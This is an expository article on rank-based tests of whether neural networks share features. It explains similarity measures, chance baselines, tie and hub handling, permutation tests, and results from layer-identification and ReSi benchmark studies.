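# Rank-Based Tests of Whether Neural Networks Share Features, and Their Chance Baselines

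## What it means for two units to respond to the same feature

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple components. Training sets the strengths of the connections between these components, but nobody assigns them jobs. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the components do, and often whether part of one network does the same job as part of another. They usually score many candidate pairs for similarity, rank them, and compare the result with what chance would produce.

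A *unit* is a component of a network whose output researchers can read as a number, such as a neuron or a channel in an image network. A channel is a pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image. A *feature* is a property of the input that something in the network responds to, such as a curved edge, a dog's head, or a comma just before the current word.

A unit often responds to several features, and a feature is often spread over several units. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, which share no common feature. One layer of the same network contains a clean car detector, and the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. A feature spread out like this corresponds to a *direction*, a weighted sum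 of many units' outputs. The car detector is at the end of a *circuit*, a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular computation. This circuit detects windows at the top of an image patch and wheels at the bottom.

### The universality hypothesis

*Zoom In* presents three speculative claims about neural networks. The last, the universality hypothesis, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) had already asked in *Convergent Learning* whether separately trained networks learn largely the same features, but Olah and colleagues explained how the answer would affect research. If universality holds in a strong form, researchers could build something like a periodic table of visual features and look up each new network's features in it. If it mostly fails, they would have to study a handful of important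 models one at a time and hope that those models stop changing every year.

"Zoom In" presents limited evidence that different networks learn the same features, and calls it "anecdotal". It reports curve detectors, and detectors for a boundary between fine detail and blur, in four image networks with different designs (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). It also reports a couple of such low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet's photographs of objects. Earlier studies had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but "Zoom In" does not treat those correlations as conclusive evidence of shared features, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies could correlate strongly and still be different features.

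The evidence has grown since, but it is not unanimous. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) collects reports of similar representations across random starting points, network widths, architectures, training datasets, and even between vision and language. But Zhong and colleagues claimed in 2023 that networks trained on identical data for modular addition (clock arithmetic) learned entirely different circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) disputes this on the grounds that those networks' internal quantities have equivalent geometry and topology.

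Part of that disagreement is about the level at which to compare networks. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) distinguishes four levels: two networks may give the same outputs, compute them by the same steps, hold the same information, or contain individual components that do the same specialised work. Matching individual units tests only the last of these, so two networks could agree on every output and still fail the test.

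### Turning responses into a score

The *probe dataset* is the set of inputs on which a researcher measures responses, and it may differ from the training data. A unit's *activation profile* is the list of its responses to every input in the probe dataset. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) represents a layer's responses as a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron, so a profile is a column. In a language model, each entry in a profile is usually the response to one token (a word or piece of a word). In an image network, a channel responds at every position, so a single picture supplies 3,025 entries for each first-layer channel in the networks that Li and colleagues trained.

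A *similarity score* reduces two profiles to one number. Here is an invented case with five photographs and three units.

| Photograph | Unit A (network 1) | Unit B (network 2) | Unit C (network 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Dog on a sofa | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Cat | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Bus | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The most common score is the Pearson correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

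Subtracting each unit's mean (2 for A, 4 for B) leaves deviations of 3, 2, −1, −2, −2 for A and 5, 3, 0, −4, −4 for B. Multiplying the two deviations for each photograph and adding the products gives 37. Dividing by √(22 × 66), about 38.1, gives a correlation of 0.97 between A and B. The correlation between A and C is exactly 0. B's readings are about twice as high as A's, but correlation does not depend on the scale of the activations, which is why Li and colleagues chose it. They also repeated their matching with mutual information, which can detect relationships that correlation misses, and seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

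Cosine similarity uses the same formula as Pearson correlation but without subtracting the means. It gives 0.98 for A with B and 0.68 for A with C. The second value is fairly high only because neither unit ever goes below zero. The same problem arises in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026), where the quantities compared are all non-negative. Any two of them have a positive cosine similarity even if they are unrelated, and the similarity is higher for those that are active on more images.

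Even the 0.97 correlation depends on which photographs the probe dataset contains. Unit A seems to be a dog detector. Unit B might be one too, or it might be a fur detector, since it reads 4 for the cat. If the dataset also contained a fur coat (A reads 0, B reads 8) and a hairless dog (A reads 4, B reads 0), the correlation over all seven photographs would be 0.39, even though neither unit had changed.

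### Three questions under one phrase

When researchers say that a network has "the same features across datasets", they may be asking any of three things.

The two measurements being compared may come from one network tested on two probe datasets. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) took a single network trained to recognise scenes and labelled 123 of its neurons with the concept that activated each one most. They did this once with each of two collections of annotated photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. For 60 of the neurons, the two labels were very different. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled a pool-table detector on ADE20k and a horse detector on Pascal. What the network had learned was the same both times, so the disagreement shows that a measurement made on one set of inputs may not carry over to another.

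They may instead mean two networks trained on different data and then measured on the same inputs. This comes closest to the universality hypothesis as *Zoom In* states it. Mahner and colleagues ran a large comparison of this kind, using 162 vision models and 22,248 photographs of objects from outside the common training sets. Rather than match neurons, they summarised each model by 50 dimensions, each a list of weights over the same photographs, and measured how reliably each dimension reappeared in the other models. The models differ in architecture and training objective as well as in training data, so a dimension that recurs across them does so despite all three kinds of difference.

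The last possibility is two networks that differ only in random seed, which sets the starting values of the connections before training. Li and colleagues trained four such networks, whose accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of one another, and asked whether they had learned the same features. Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2-style language models on 100 million tokens and counted only 1 to 5% of neurons as universal. They chose models that differed only in seed because this comparison is the most favourable to finding agreement. If changing the seed is the smallest possible change, the agreement between such networks should be a rough upper bound on the agreement between networks that differ more.

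A good result on one of these questions does not transfer to the others. Networks trained on the same data may agree because they all learned the same quirk of that data, and changing the seed would never reveal it. Some studies vary two things together. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compares many pairs of models on many probe datasets. A pair's similarity shifted from one dataset to the next, but pairs relatively similar on one dataset tended to be relatively similar on another (mean correlation 0.756). This is some reason to trust the ranking of the scores more than their values.

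### Why both profiles need the same inputs

The correlation formula multiplies A's response to each photograph by B's response to the same photograph, so it makes sense only if entry *i* refers to the same photograph in both lists. Reordering B's five readings to 0, 9, 0, 4, 7 lowers the correlation with A from 0.97 to about −0.10. When the two profiles come from different photographs, any pairing of their entries is arbitrary, and so is the resulting correlation.

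Researchers can compare networks with different training data or different seeds by feeding them the same probe dataset. The inputs can differ if they come in pairs, such as a photograph for a vision model and its caption for a language model. Comparing a single network's responses to two probe datasets is harder. ADE20k has 19,733 images and Pascal has 10,103, so a unit's two profiles differ in length, and no photograph in one dataset corresponds to a particular photograph in the other. The researcher has to replace each profile with a description whose entries mean the same thing for both datasets. Concept labels are one such description. Another is the list of the unit's correlations with every other unit in its network, computed separately on each dataset, so that entry 7 always refers to unit 7.

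### What a score of 0.4 is worth

A similarity score of 0.4 can be weak in one study and strong in another. In the first layer of the networks that Li and colleagues compared, the correlation between a unit and its best available match ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so 0.4 would be among the poorest matches. Mahner and colleagues used an averaged squared cosine corrected for chance, and the highest score for any of 8,100 dimensions was 0.54. On that measure, 0.4 would be a strong result, especially since separate runs on the same model agreed only to about 0.84.

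Knowing the formula for a similarity score isn't enough to interpret its value. Klabunde and colleagues point out that a cosine of 0.95 still leaves an angle of 18 degrees between two vectors, and that some scores rise with the number of dimensions even when both representations are random. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports agreement of 0.98 to 0.99 between twin measurements on trained networks, but two untrained networks reached 0.71 and 0.72. A positive score can also be lower than the score of a control. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) compares language models with recordings from human brains. On one of its datasets, the average profile similarity was 0.10, while the best matched control, built to lack the relation being tested, reached 0.38.

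How easily chance produces a high correlation depends heavily on the amount of data. Unit B's five readings have 120 possible orderings, and 28 of them correlate with A at 0.4 or more, so a random ordering would reach 0.4 almost one time in four. In general, if every ordering is equally likely, the correlation of two profiles with *n* entries averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(*n* − 1), which is 0.5 for five photographs and 0.01 for 10,001.

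A correlation above chance is not enough to identify a unit's counterpart. If four hundred units in the second network all correlate with A at about 0.4, every one of them may beat chance, but none stands out as A's match. Rank alone is not enough either, because some candidate always ranks first, even in a pool of unrelated units. The score must therefore be compared with both the rest of the pool and chance.

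### From "above chance" to "same feature"

The step from a result above chance to a shared feature rests on four premises.

1. The similarity score tracks the feature. It is high when two units respond to the same property of the input. It is not high merely because both units are active most of the time, or because they respond to different properties that tend to turn up together, like fur and dogs.

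2. The probe dataset exercises the feature. It contains enough inputs with the property, and enough without it, for a unit's response to show. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and in 0.5% of ADE20k images, according to Ramaswamy and colleagues, so a dog detector has far more occasion to reveal itself on Pascal.

3. The chance baseline keeps everything except the shared feature. Shuffling B's readings keeps the numbers and destroys their pairing with A's. For circuits, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses random sets of connections of the same size. In either case, the real comparison and the simulated one should differ in the relation under test and in nothing else that could move the score.

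4. The baseline repeats any search that was made. One unrelated candidate reaches 0.4 on the five photographs about 23% of the time. The best of ten independent ones does so about 93% of the time. A researcher who reports the best of ten therefore has to compare it with the best of ten under chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, build this rule into their baseline for whole layers, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) follows it by shuffling the inputs 500 times for each pair of models and searching all pairs of layers again after every shuffle.

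A score above chance supports the claim that two units respond to the same feature only if all four conditions hold. If one fails, the score may still be far above chance for another reason.

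## Ranking candidates when the correct match is known

In some experiments, researchers know the correct match in advance. If they measure one unit on two probe datasets, its match in the second dataset is the same unit. If they train two networks with the same architecture, the third layer of one corresponds to the third layer of the other. With a *known match*, they can rank all the candidates by similarity and compare the correct one's rank with the rank expected by chance.

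The *query* is the unit or layer to be matched. Its candidate pool holds *N* candidates, one of which is the correct match. The match's rank *r* is one plus the number of candidates with higher similarity scores. Rank 1 means that no wrong candidate scored higher than the match, and rank *N* means that every wrong candidate did.

### What luck would give

If the scores carry no information about which candidate is the match, the match has probability 1/*N* of being at each of the *N* ranks. The chance value of every rank statistic follows from this distribution.

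The *mean rank* under chance is the average of the whole numbers from 1 to *N*:

$$E[r] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N} r = \frac{N+1}{2}$$

If *N* candidates are ranked at random, the rank of the correct match has mean (*N* + 1)/2 and variance (*N*² − 1)/12. *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (2022) uses these two formulas to correct for chance in link prediction, where programs rank candidates for a missing fact in a database. The correction matters because the mean rank expected by chance depends on the number of candidates. A mean rank of 40 is far better than chance with 1,000 candidates, where the expected rank is 500.5, but worse than chance with 50, where it is 25.5.

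The *top-k rate* is the share of queries whose match ranks in the first *k* of *N* positions. Its chance value is *k*/*N*.

The *mean reciprocal rank* averages 1/*r* over the queries. Under chance it is

$$E\left[\frac{1}{r}\right] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{i} = \frac{H_N}{N}$$

where *H_N* is the sum of 1/*i* up to *N*. This statistic depends almost entirely on the top of the list. A match that slips from first to second place costs it 0.5, and one that slips from 50th to 51st costs it 0.0004.

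The *share of wrong candidates beaten* is (*N* − *r*)/(*N* − 1), because *N* − *r* of the *N* − 1 wrong candidates score lower than the match. Substituting the chance mean rank for *r* gives exactly 0.5 for any pool size.

| Chance value of | *N* = 10 | *N* = 100 | *N* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rank | 5.5 | 50.5 | 500.5 |
| Top-1 rate | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Top-10 rate | 100% | 10% | 1% |
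| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.293 | 0.052 | 0.0075 |
| Share of wrong candidates beaten | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last statistic is easy to compare between studies because its chance baseline is always 0.5, but it can make a result look better than it is. In a pool of 10,000, a correct match that ranks above 99% of the wrong candidates still ranks below about 100 of them.

### A significant result with almost no correct matches

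Suppose there are 100 candidates and 50 independent queries, and the observed mean rank is 40. If the ranking is random, one rank has a standard deviation of √(9,999/12), about 28.9, so the mean of 50 ranks has a standard error of 28.9/√50, about 4.1. The observed mean is 2.6 standard errors below the chance mean of 50.5, and a mean that low would occur by chance only about once in 200 experiments.

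A mean rank of 40 can occur even when hardly any matches rank first. For example, ranks spread evenly from 1 to 79 average 40, but the match comes first for only one query in 79, or 1.3%. In that case, there is a slightly better than even chance that none of the 50 queries ranks its match first. The mean of 40 does show a weak tendency for matches to score higher than other candidates.

A test on the mean rank can also miss an effect that a count of first places detects. If 5 of the 50 matches come first and the other 45 are scattered at random below first place, the mean rank is about 46. That is only 1.1 standard errors better than chance, so the difference would not be significant. But five or more matches would come first by chance in only about one in 7,000 experiments.

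| | Chance | Weak tendency everywhere | Five exact matches, the rest random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rank | 50.5 | 40 | 46 |
| Top-1 rate | 1% | 1.3% | 10% |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.052 | 0.063 | 0.138 |
| Share of wrong candidates beaten | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The top-1 rate and the mean reciprocal rank are the relevant statistics for the claim that particular units have particular counterparts. The mean rank suits the weaker claim that counterparts resemble each other more than other pairs do. Researchers have to choose the statistic before they see the results, because picking the best of four afterwards raises the score expected by chance.

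### The Mann-Whitney test and AUC

The share of wrong candidates beaten is an older statistic, the Mann-Whitney *U* divided by the number of pairs. The Mann-Whitney test compares two groups of scores by forming every pair with one score from each group, and *U* is the number of pairs in which the first group's score is higher. With a single query, the first group contains only the match's score and the second contains the *N* − 1 wrong candidates' scores, so *U* = *N* − *r*. Dividing by the *N* − 1 pairs gives (*N* − *r*)/(*N* − 1).

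The same fraction is the *AUC*, or area under the ROC curve. The ROC curve plots the share of true matches accepted against the share of wrong candidates accepted as the threshold for accepting a pair is lowered. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen true match scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong candidate. *Measuring the Measures* uses AUC as one of three scores for how well similarity measures separate families of vision models.

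With many queries, researchers can either calculate an AUC for each query and average them, or pool all the scores and calculate one AUC. The two results can differ. Suppose one query gives its match 0.9 and a wrong candidate 0.8, while another gives its match 0.4 and a wrong candidate 0.3. The match scores higher in each query, so the average AUC is 1. Pooling also compares scores across queries, and the second query's match (0.4) scores below the first query's wrong candidate (0.8). Matches then score higher in only three of four comparisons, so the pooled AUC is 0.75. Pooling is right if the researchers plan to accept every pair above one fixed threshold. For finding each unit's counterpart, the average is better because a query whose scores all run high does not distort it.

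### Ties and silent units

Ties are common when activations are mostly zero or when the score takes only a few values. If *b* wrong candidates score higher than the match and *t* score the same, the match's rank could be anything from *b* + 1 to *b* + *t* + 1. With the best of these ranks, a useless measure that gave every pair a score of zero would put every match in first place. The midpoint, *b* + 1 + *t*/2, keeps the chance mean at (*N* + 1)/2. It also counts each tie as half a win, which keeps the chance AUC at 0.5. For top-*k* rates, breaking ties at random does the equivalent.

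Software often breaks ties by position in the list instead. If the candidates are listed in the same order as the units they match, so that unit 7's match is in position 7, matches near the start of the list will rank above the candidates they tie with, and matches near the end will rank below them.

A *silent unit* gives the same output, usually zero, for every input in the probe dataset. Its standard deviation is zero, so its correlation with anything is 0/0, which is undefined. NumPy, the standard Python array library, puts undefined values last when it sorts in ascending order. Reversing that order to get the highest scores first puts all the silent units at the top.

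Replacing the undefined scores with zero prevents this but can favor the correct match even when it has nothing in common with the query. Suppose that 60 of 100 candidates are silent, that every query's match is among the 40 active ones, and that the score is the absolute value of the correlation. An active match will then beat all 60 silent candidates, so by chance its mean rank is 20.5 and it beats about 80% of the wrong candidates on average. The uniform-rank formulas fail here because the match is not equally likely to land in every position. The simplest remedy is to remove silent units from both the queries and the pool before ranking, use the smaller *N* for the chance values, and report how many units were dropped.

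### Queries that share a pool

The standard error of 4.1 in the example assumes that the 50 ranks are independent, but ranks from a single experiment rarely are. All 50 queries are compared with the same 100 candidates, so one candidate with unusually high scores can push many correct matches down the ranking at once. The queries may also resemble one another. If six of them are dog detectors, a probe dataset with few dogs will make all six ranks unreliable.

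Even slight dependence matters. If the ranks of two queries have an average correlation ρ, the standard error of the mean over *Q* queries becomes

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{Q}}\sqrt{1+(Q-1)\rho}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of one rank. With 50 queries and a ρ of only 0.05, the standard error rises from 4.1 to 7.6. The observed mean of 40 is then 1.4 standard errors below chance instead of 2.6, and would no longer count as significant. The 50 queries are worth about 14 independent ones.

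*Hubs* are candidates that rank high for many queries. For instance, a unit that tracks the overall contrast of a photograph may correlate moderately with most units in another network without being the counterpart of any of them. If each candidate is the match of at most one query, a hub that ranks first for 30 queries is the wrong answer for at least 29.

Hubs can also make a result look better than it is. In the extreme case, every query produces the same order of the 100 candidates. Suppose the researchers keep only the 50 most active units as queries, and the matches of these units happen to fill the top 50 places in that order. The mean rank is then 25.5, about six standard errors better than the uniform formula predicts, although the scores contain no information about which candidate belongs to which query.

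### Shuffling the assignment

Researchers can address both problems by shuffling which match is assigned to which query. They compute the table of scores once, with a row for each query and a column for each candidate. Then they randomly reassign the known matches among the queries, look up the rank of each query's new match in that query's row, and recalculate the statistic. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a null distribution, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that do at least as well as the true assignment.

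This procedure changes only the pairing and leaves the scores fixed, so it preserves hubs and the similarity between queries. In the extreme case above, every shuffle gives a mean rank of 25.5, so the observed mean rank of 25.5 is no better than chance.

This invented example has three queries and three candidates, so readers can check it by hand. The true matches are X for query 1, Y for query 2 and Z for query 3.

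| | Candidate X | Candidate Y | Candidate Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Query 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Query 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

X is a hub because it ranks first in every row. The true matches have ranks 1, 2 and 2, which sum to 5. The six possible assignments have rank sums of 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 7. Their average is 6, which corresponds to a mean rank of 2, the value given by (*N* + 1)/2. One wrong assignment also sums to 5, so a random assignment would do this well one time in three. Under all six assignments, the query assigned X succeeds and the other two fail, so the top-1 rate is always one in three and cannot be evidence of a shared feature.

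If each query and its match come from the same layer, shuffling within each layer gives a fairer baseline than shuffling freely. A free shuffle will pair units from different layers, such as the first and the fifth, so the true assignment may score higher only because units in the same layer tend to resemble each other.

### Testing the measure with corresponding layers

Known matches can also test the similarity measure itself. If researchers are confident that two layers correspond, a good measure should find the match. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed this sanity check in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They trained ten image networks with the same architecture but different random starting values. For each layer of each network, they looked for the most similar layer in each of the other nine. The correct match was the layer in the same position.

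The networks had ten layers, and Kornblith and colleagues left out the last, which outputs the class scores. That left nine candidates, so random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. They also trained Transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, to translate English into German, and repeated the check on them. These had 12 sublayers, so chance was 8.3%. The Transformer figures below come from activations recorded after the residual connection, which adds a sublayer's input to its output.

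| Measure | Image networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| *Chance* | *11.1%* | *8.3%* |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 95.2% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% | 84.7% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6% |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel (width 0.4) | 99.1% | 98.1% |

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of one layer's neurons and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. SVCCA first discards directions in which the activations vary little, and PWCCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of a layer's activity.

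Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, works differently. Let X and Y be the two layers' response matrices, with each neuron's mean subtracted. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{T}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{T}X\|_F\,\|Y^{T}Y\|_F}$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator squares the covariance of every neuron in one layer with every neuron in the other and adds up the results (apart from a constant factor). An equivalent description is that CKA makes a table for each layer of how alike it renders every pair of inputs, and then compares the two tables.

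CKA differs from CCA in how it weights directions. Let u_X^i be the *i*th principal direction of variation among the inputs in layer X, and λ_X^i the variance along it. Mean squared CCA sums the squared overlaps ⟨u_X^i, u_Y^j⟩² between the two layers' directions with equal weight. CKA first multiplies each squared overlap by λ_X^i λ_Y^j, so directions with large variance dominate. This favours CKA because networks trained from different starting values tend to share their large-variance directions and differ in the small-variance ones, which are often noise.

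CCA also cannot tell wide layers apart on a small probe dataset, because it stays the same under every invertible linear transformation of a layer. A theorem in the same paper shows that any measure with this property gives the same score to every layer that has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, provided the layer's responses span the full space of inputs.

Hubs also seem to explain some of the poor results. Kornblith and colleagues found that linear HSIC, the numerator of linear CKA, was right only 22.2% of the time. It grows with the size of the activations, so a layer with large activations will tend to score high against every query. Linear CKA divides by each layer's own size, which removes that advantage and raises the accuracy to 99.3%. PWCCA's 11.1% is what would result if a single layer ranked first for every query. Mean CCA correlation's 1.4% is well below chance, so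 that measure must systematically rank wrong layers above the correct one.

Earlier studies suggested that the intermediate layers of separately trained networks had little in common. Kornblith and colleagues' result makes it more likely that those studies used flawed measures, at least in networks like these. Using CKA, they also found that networks trained on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, had similar early layers but less similar late ones. Untrained networks were much less similar to the trained ones, so the agreement did not come from the architecture alone.

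On Transformers, linear CKA did worse than every version of CCA in the table, so CKA is not always the better choice. All the measures did far better than chance. CCA's problem with wide layers did not arise because the Transformers' layers all have the same width and the researchers used 75,804 tokens, far more than the number of neurons in a layer.

### Does distance track function?

A measure scores better on layer identification if it ignores differences caused by random starting values, but some of those differences affect what a network does. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argued in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that a good measure should respond to changes that alter a network's behaviour and ignore the rest.

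They began with two informal checks on the language model BERT. When they compared versions trained from different random seeds, PWCCA put the two seventh layers further apart than either was from any other layer in its own network. CKA did much better. Then they deleted a layer's principal components, starting with the directions of least variance, and trained a simple classifier on what remained to judge whether film-review sentences were positive or negative. They counted a deletion as detectable once a measure put the reduced layer further from the original than a change of seed would. For the last layer, CKA detected the deletion only once 97% of the components were gone, when the classifier's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63% (chance was 50%). PWCCA detected it once about 55% were gone, when accuracy was still 75%.

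So CKA responded little to a change of seed but also little to lost information, while PWCCA responded strongly to both. Ding and colleagues measured this more systematically with the following procedure.

1. Collect a set of representations that vary in some respect, such as the layer or the seed.
2. Choose a numerical measure of function, such as a classifier's accuracy, and take the representation with the highest value as the reference.
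3. For every other representation, record its distance from the reference and how much its function differs from the reference's.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the distances and the functional differences.

Here the researchers know the order the distances should follow, but the pool has no single right answer. Spearman's rank correlation replaces the expected and measured lists with ranks and takes the ordinary correlation of those ranks, with a chance value of 0. The researchers also reported Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that both lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. CKA reached a τ of 0.685 on one of the layer tests, which means that about 84% of pairs were in the right order if there were no ties.

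Their third measure was the orthogonal Procrustes distance. It rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the gap that remains. The Spearman correlations for language models were:

| What varied | Measure of function | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and seed | Question-answering classifier | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Layer and seed | Sentiment classifier | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
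| Deleted components and seed | Sentiment classifier | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences that defeat word-overlap shortcuts | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonym stress test | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Number stress test | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

CKA scored highest when the layer varied, and PWCCA scored highest when components were removed. Procrustes scored highest only on the antonym test, but it was close to the top score nearly everywhere and had the highest average. The 100 models in the fine-tuning seed row started from the same pretrained model and performed about equally on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on the hard sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures detected part of this difference from responses to ordinary sentences alone. Some of the seed sensitivity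 that counted against PWCCA in the informal check therefore reflected a real difference in behaviour.

No measure did well on the two stress tests. In most layers, the correlations for the number test were not significant even under the assumption of independence, and Ding and colleagues pointed out that the 100 models were not independent because they came from only ten pretraining seeds. For the same reason, the researchers calculated no confidence intervals for the first three rows of the table, where 120 or 140 representations came from only ten models. They did calculate them for the fine-tuning row, where PWCCA beat Procrustes, which beat CKA, in most layers.

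An invented example shows why the three measures disagree. Suppose two layers vary along the same two directions. Layer X has strengths 10 and 3, and layer Y has strengths 10 and 0.1, so Y has almost lost the weaker direction. CCA ignores strength and gives a distance of exactly 0. CKA depends on the fourth powers of the strengths, so the stronger direction dominates and the distance is 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. The squared Procrustes distance, after scaling both layers to the same overall size, is 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 2. Only the Procrustes distance changes much when the weaker direction is nearly lost, which matters if that direction carries something the network uses.

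### The ReSi benchmark

Ding and colleagues tested a few measures on a few kinds of change. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024; presented at the ICLR conference in 2025) extended the approach to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets. The benchmark has six tests, and its networks process images, text, or graphs such as citation networks, where the task is to label each paper.

| Test | What a good measure should show | Statistic |
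|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Less similar models differ more in accuracy | Spearman correlation |
| Output difference | Less similar models differ more in individual predictions | Spearman correlation |
| Label randomisation | Models trained with the same share of random labels are more alike than others | Area under the precision-recall curve |
| Shortcuts | Models trained with equally reliable giveaway cues are more alike than others | Area under the precision-recall curve |
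| Augmentation | Models trained on equally distorted data are more alike than others | Area under the precision-recall curve |
| Layer order | Layers further apart in a network are less similar | Spearman correlation |

For the shortcut test on images, the researchers added a coloured dot to each training picture. The colour always indicated the class for one group of models, was random for another, and indicated the correct class 75% of the time for a third. The researchers checked that models trained to rely on the dot lost accuracy, then measured every model on pictures with randomly coloured dots.

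The area under the precision-recall curve measures how well the similarity scores rank same-group pairs ahead of mixed pairs. Its chance value, unlike that of AUC, depends on how common same-group pairs are. Each group had five models. Three groups make 105 pairs, of which 30 are same-group pairs, so a random order scores about 0.3. Two groups make 45 pairs, of which 20 are same-group pairs, so a random order scores a little under 0.5. A score of 0.45 is therefore above chance with three groups but below chance with two.

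The results below are, in order, for one graph network, one language model (BERT) and one image network (ResNet18). Chance is 0 for the two Spearman columns and about 0.3 for the other two. "Neuron matching" is the one-to-one matching by correlation that Li and colleagues introduced. Jaccard similarity compares each input's nearest neighbours in the two models.

| Measure | Layer order | Label randomisation | Output difference | Shortcuts |
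|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.89 / 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.66 / 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.48 / 0.30 | 1.00 / 0.38 / 1.00 |
| Procrustes | 0.98 / 0.99 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.63 / 0.40 / 0.24 | 1.00 / 0.43 / 1.00 |
| PWCCA | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.11 | 0.44 / 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.38 / −0.32 / 0.13 | 0.43 / 0.32 / 0.99 |
| Jaccard | 0.97 / 0.96 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.35 / 1.00 | 0.42 / 0.54 / 0.36 | 0.83 / 0.64 / 1.00 |
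| Neuron matching | 0.80 / 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.46 / 0.44 / 0.72 | 0.50 / −0.01 / 0.28 | 1.00 / 0.36 / 0.97 |

Neuron matching separates the shortcut groups almost perfectly in the graph and image networks but does barely better than chance in BERT. It orders BERT's layers almost perfectly but does not order ResNet18's at all.

When Klabunde and colleagues combined the ranks from all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers had used for this purpose, ranked best for vision, and measures based on nearest neighbours also did well on graphs. Procrustes ranked in the top half in all three domains. Even a measure with a good average can do badly in a particular case. In a survey that draws on these results, Klabunde and colleagues report that Jaccard similarity had the best average on one version of the output-difference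 test, but its rank ranged from 1 to 18 across models and datasets.

Tied measures all received the best rank in their group. On the shortcut test for ResNet18, half of the 24 measures scored 1.00 to two decimal places, so that test does little to separate good measures from excellent ones. The paper also counts some correlations of only 0.21 as significant, based on the 45 pairs that ten models make. But each model appears in nine of the pairs, so the pairs aren't independent, and the weaker of these correlations may well be due to luck. Shuffling the ten models' labels instead of the 45 pairs would account for this dependence.

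### Why no measure wins everywhere

Every similarity measure ignores some differences between layers by design, and whether those differences matter depends on the test. CCA ignores how much a layer varies in each direction. This is harmless if later layers can rescale their inputs, but it's a problem if the low-variance directions are mostly noise. CKA gives those directions less weight, which helps to identify layers but hurts when the directions carry information. Neuron matching treats a rotated copy of a layer as different, which is right for claims about single neurons but too strict for testing whether two layers hold the same information.

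Even preprocessing can greatly change a measure's score. Two measures in ReSi use the same Procrustes calculation, except that one first scales both representations to the same overall size. Scaling lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.49 on BERT's label-randomisation test, but raised the correlation from −0.18 to 0.63 on the graph network's output-difference test. Activation size apparently helped in the first test and hurt in the second.

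Another pair of measures in the benchmark, the scaled Procrustes distance and an angular version of it, scored identically in all the results reported for the three example models. For scaled representations, each is an increasing function of the other, so any test based on ranks gives both the same score.

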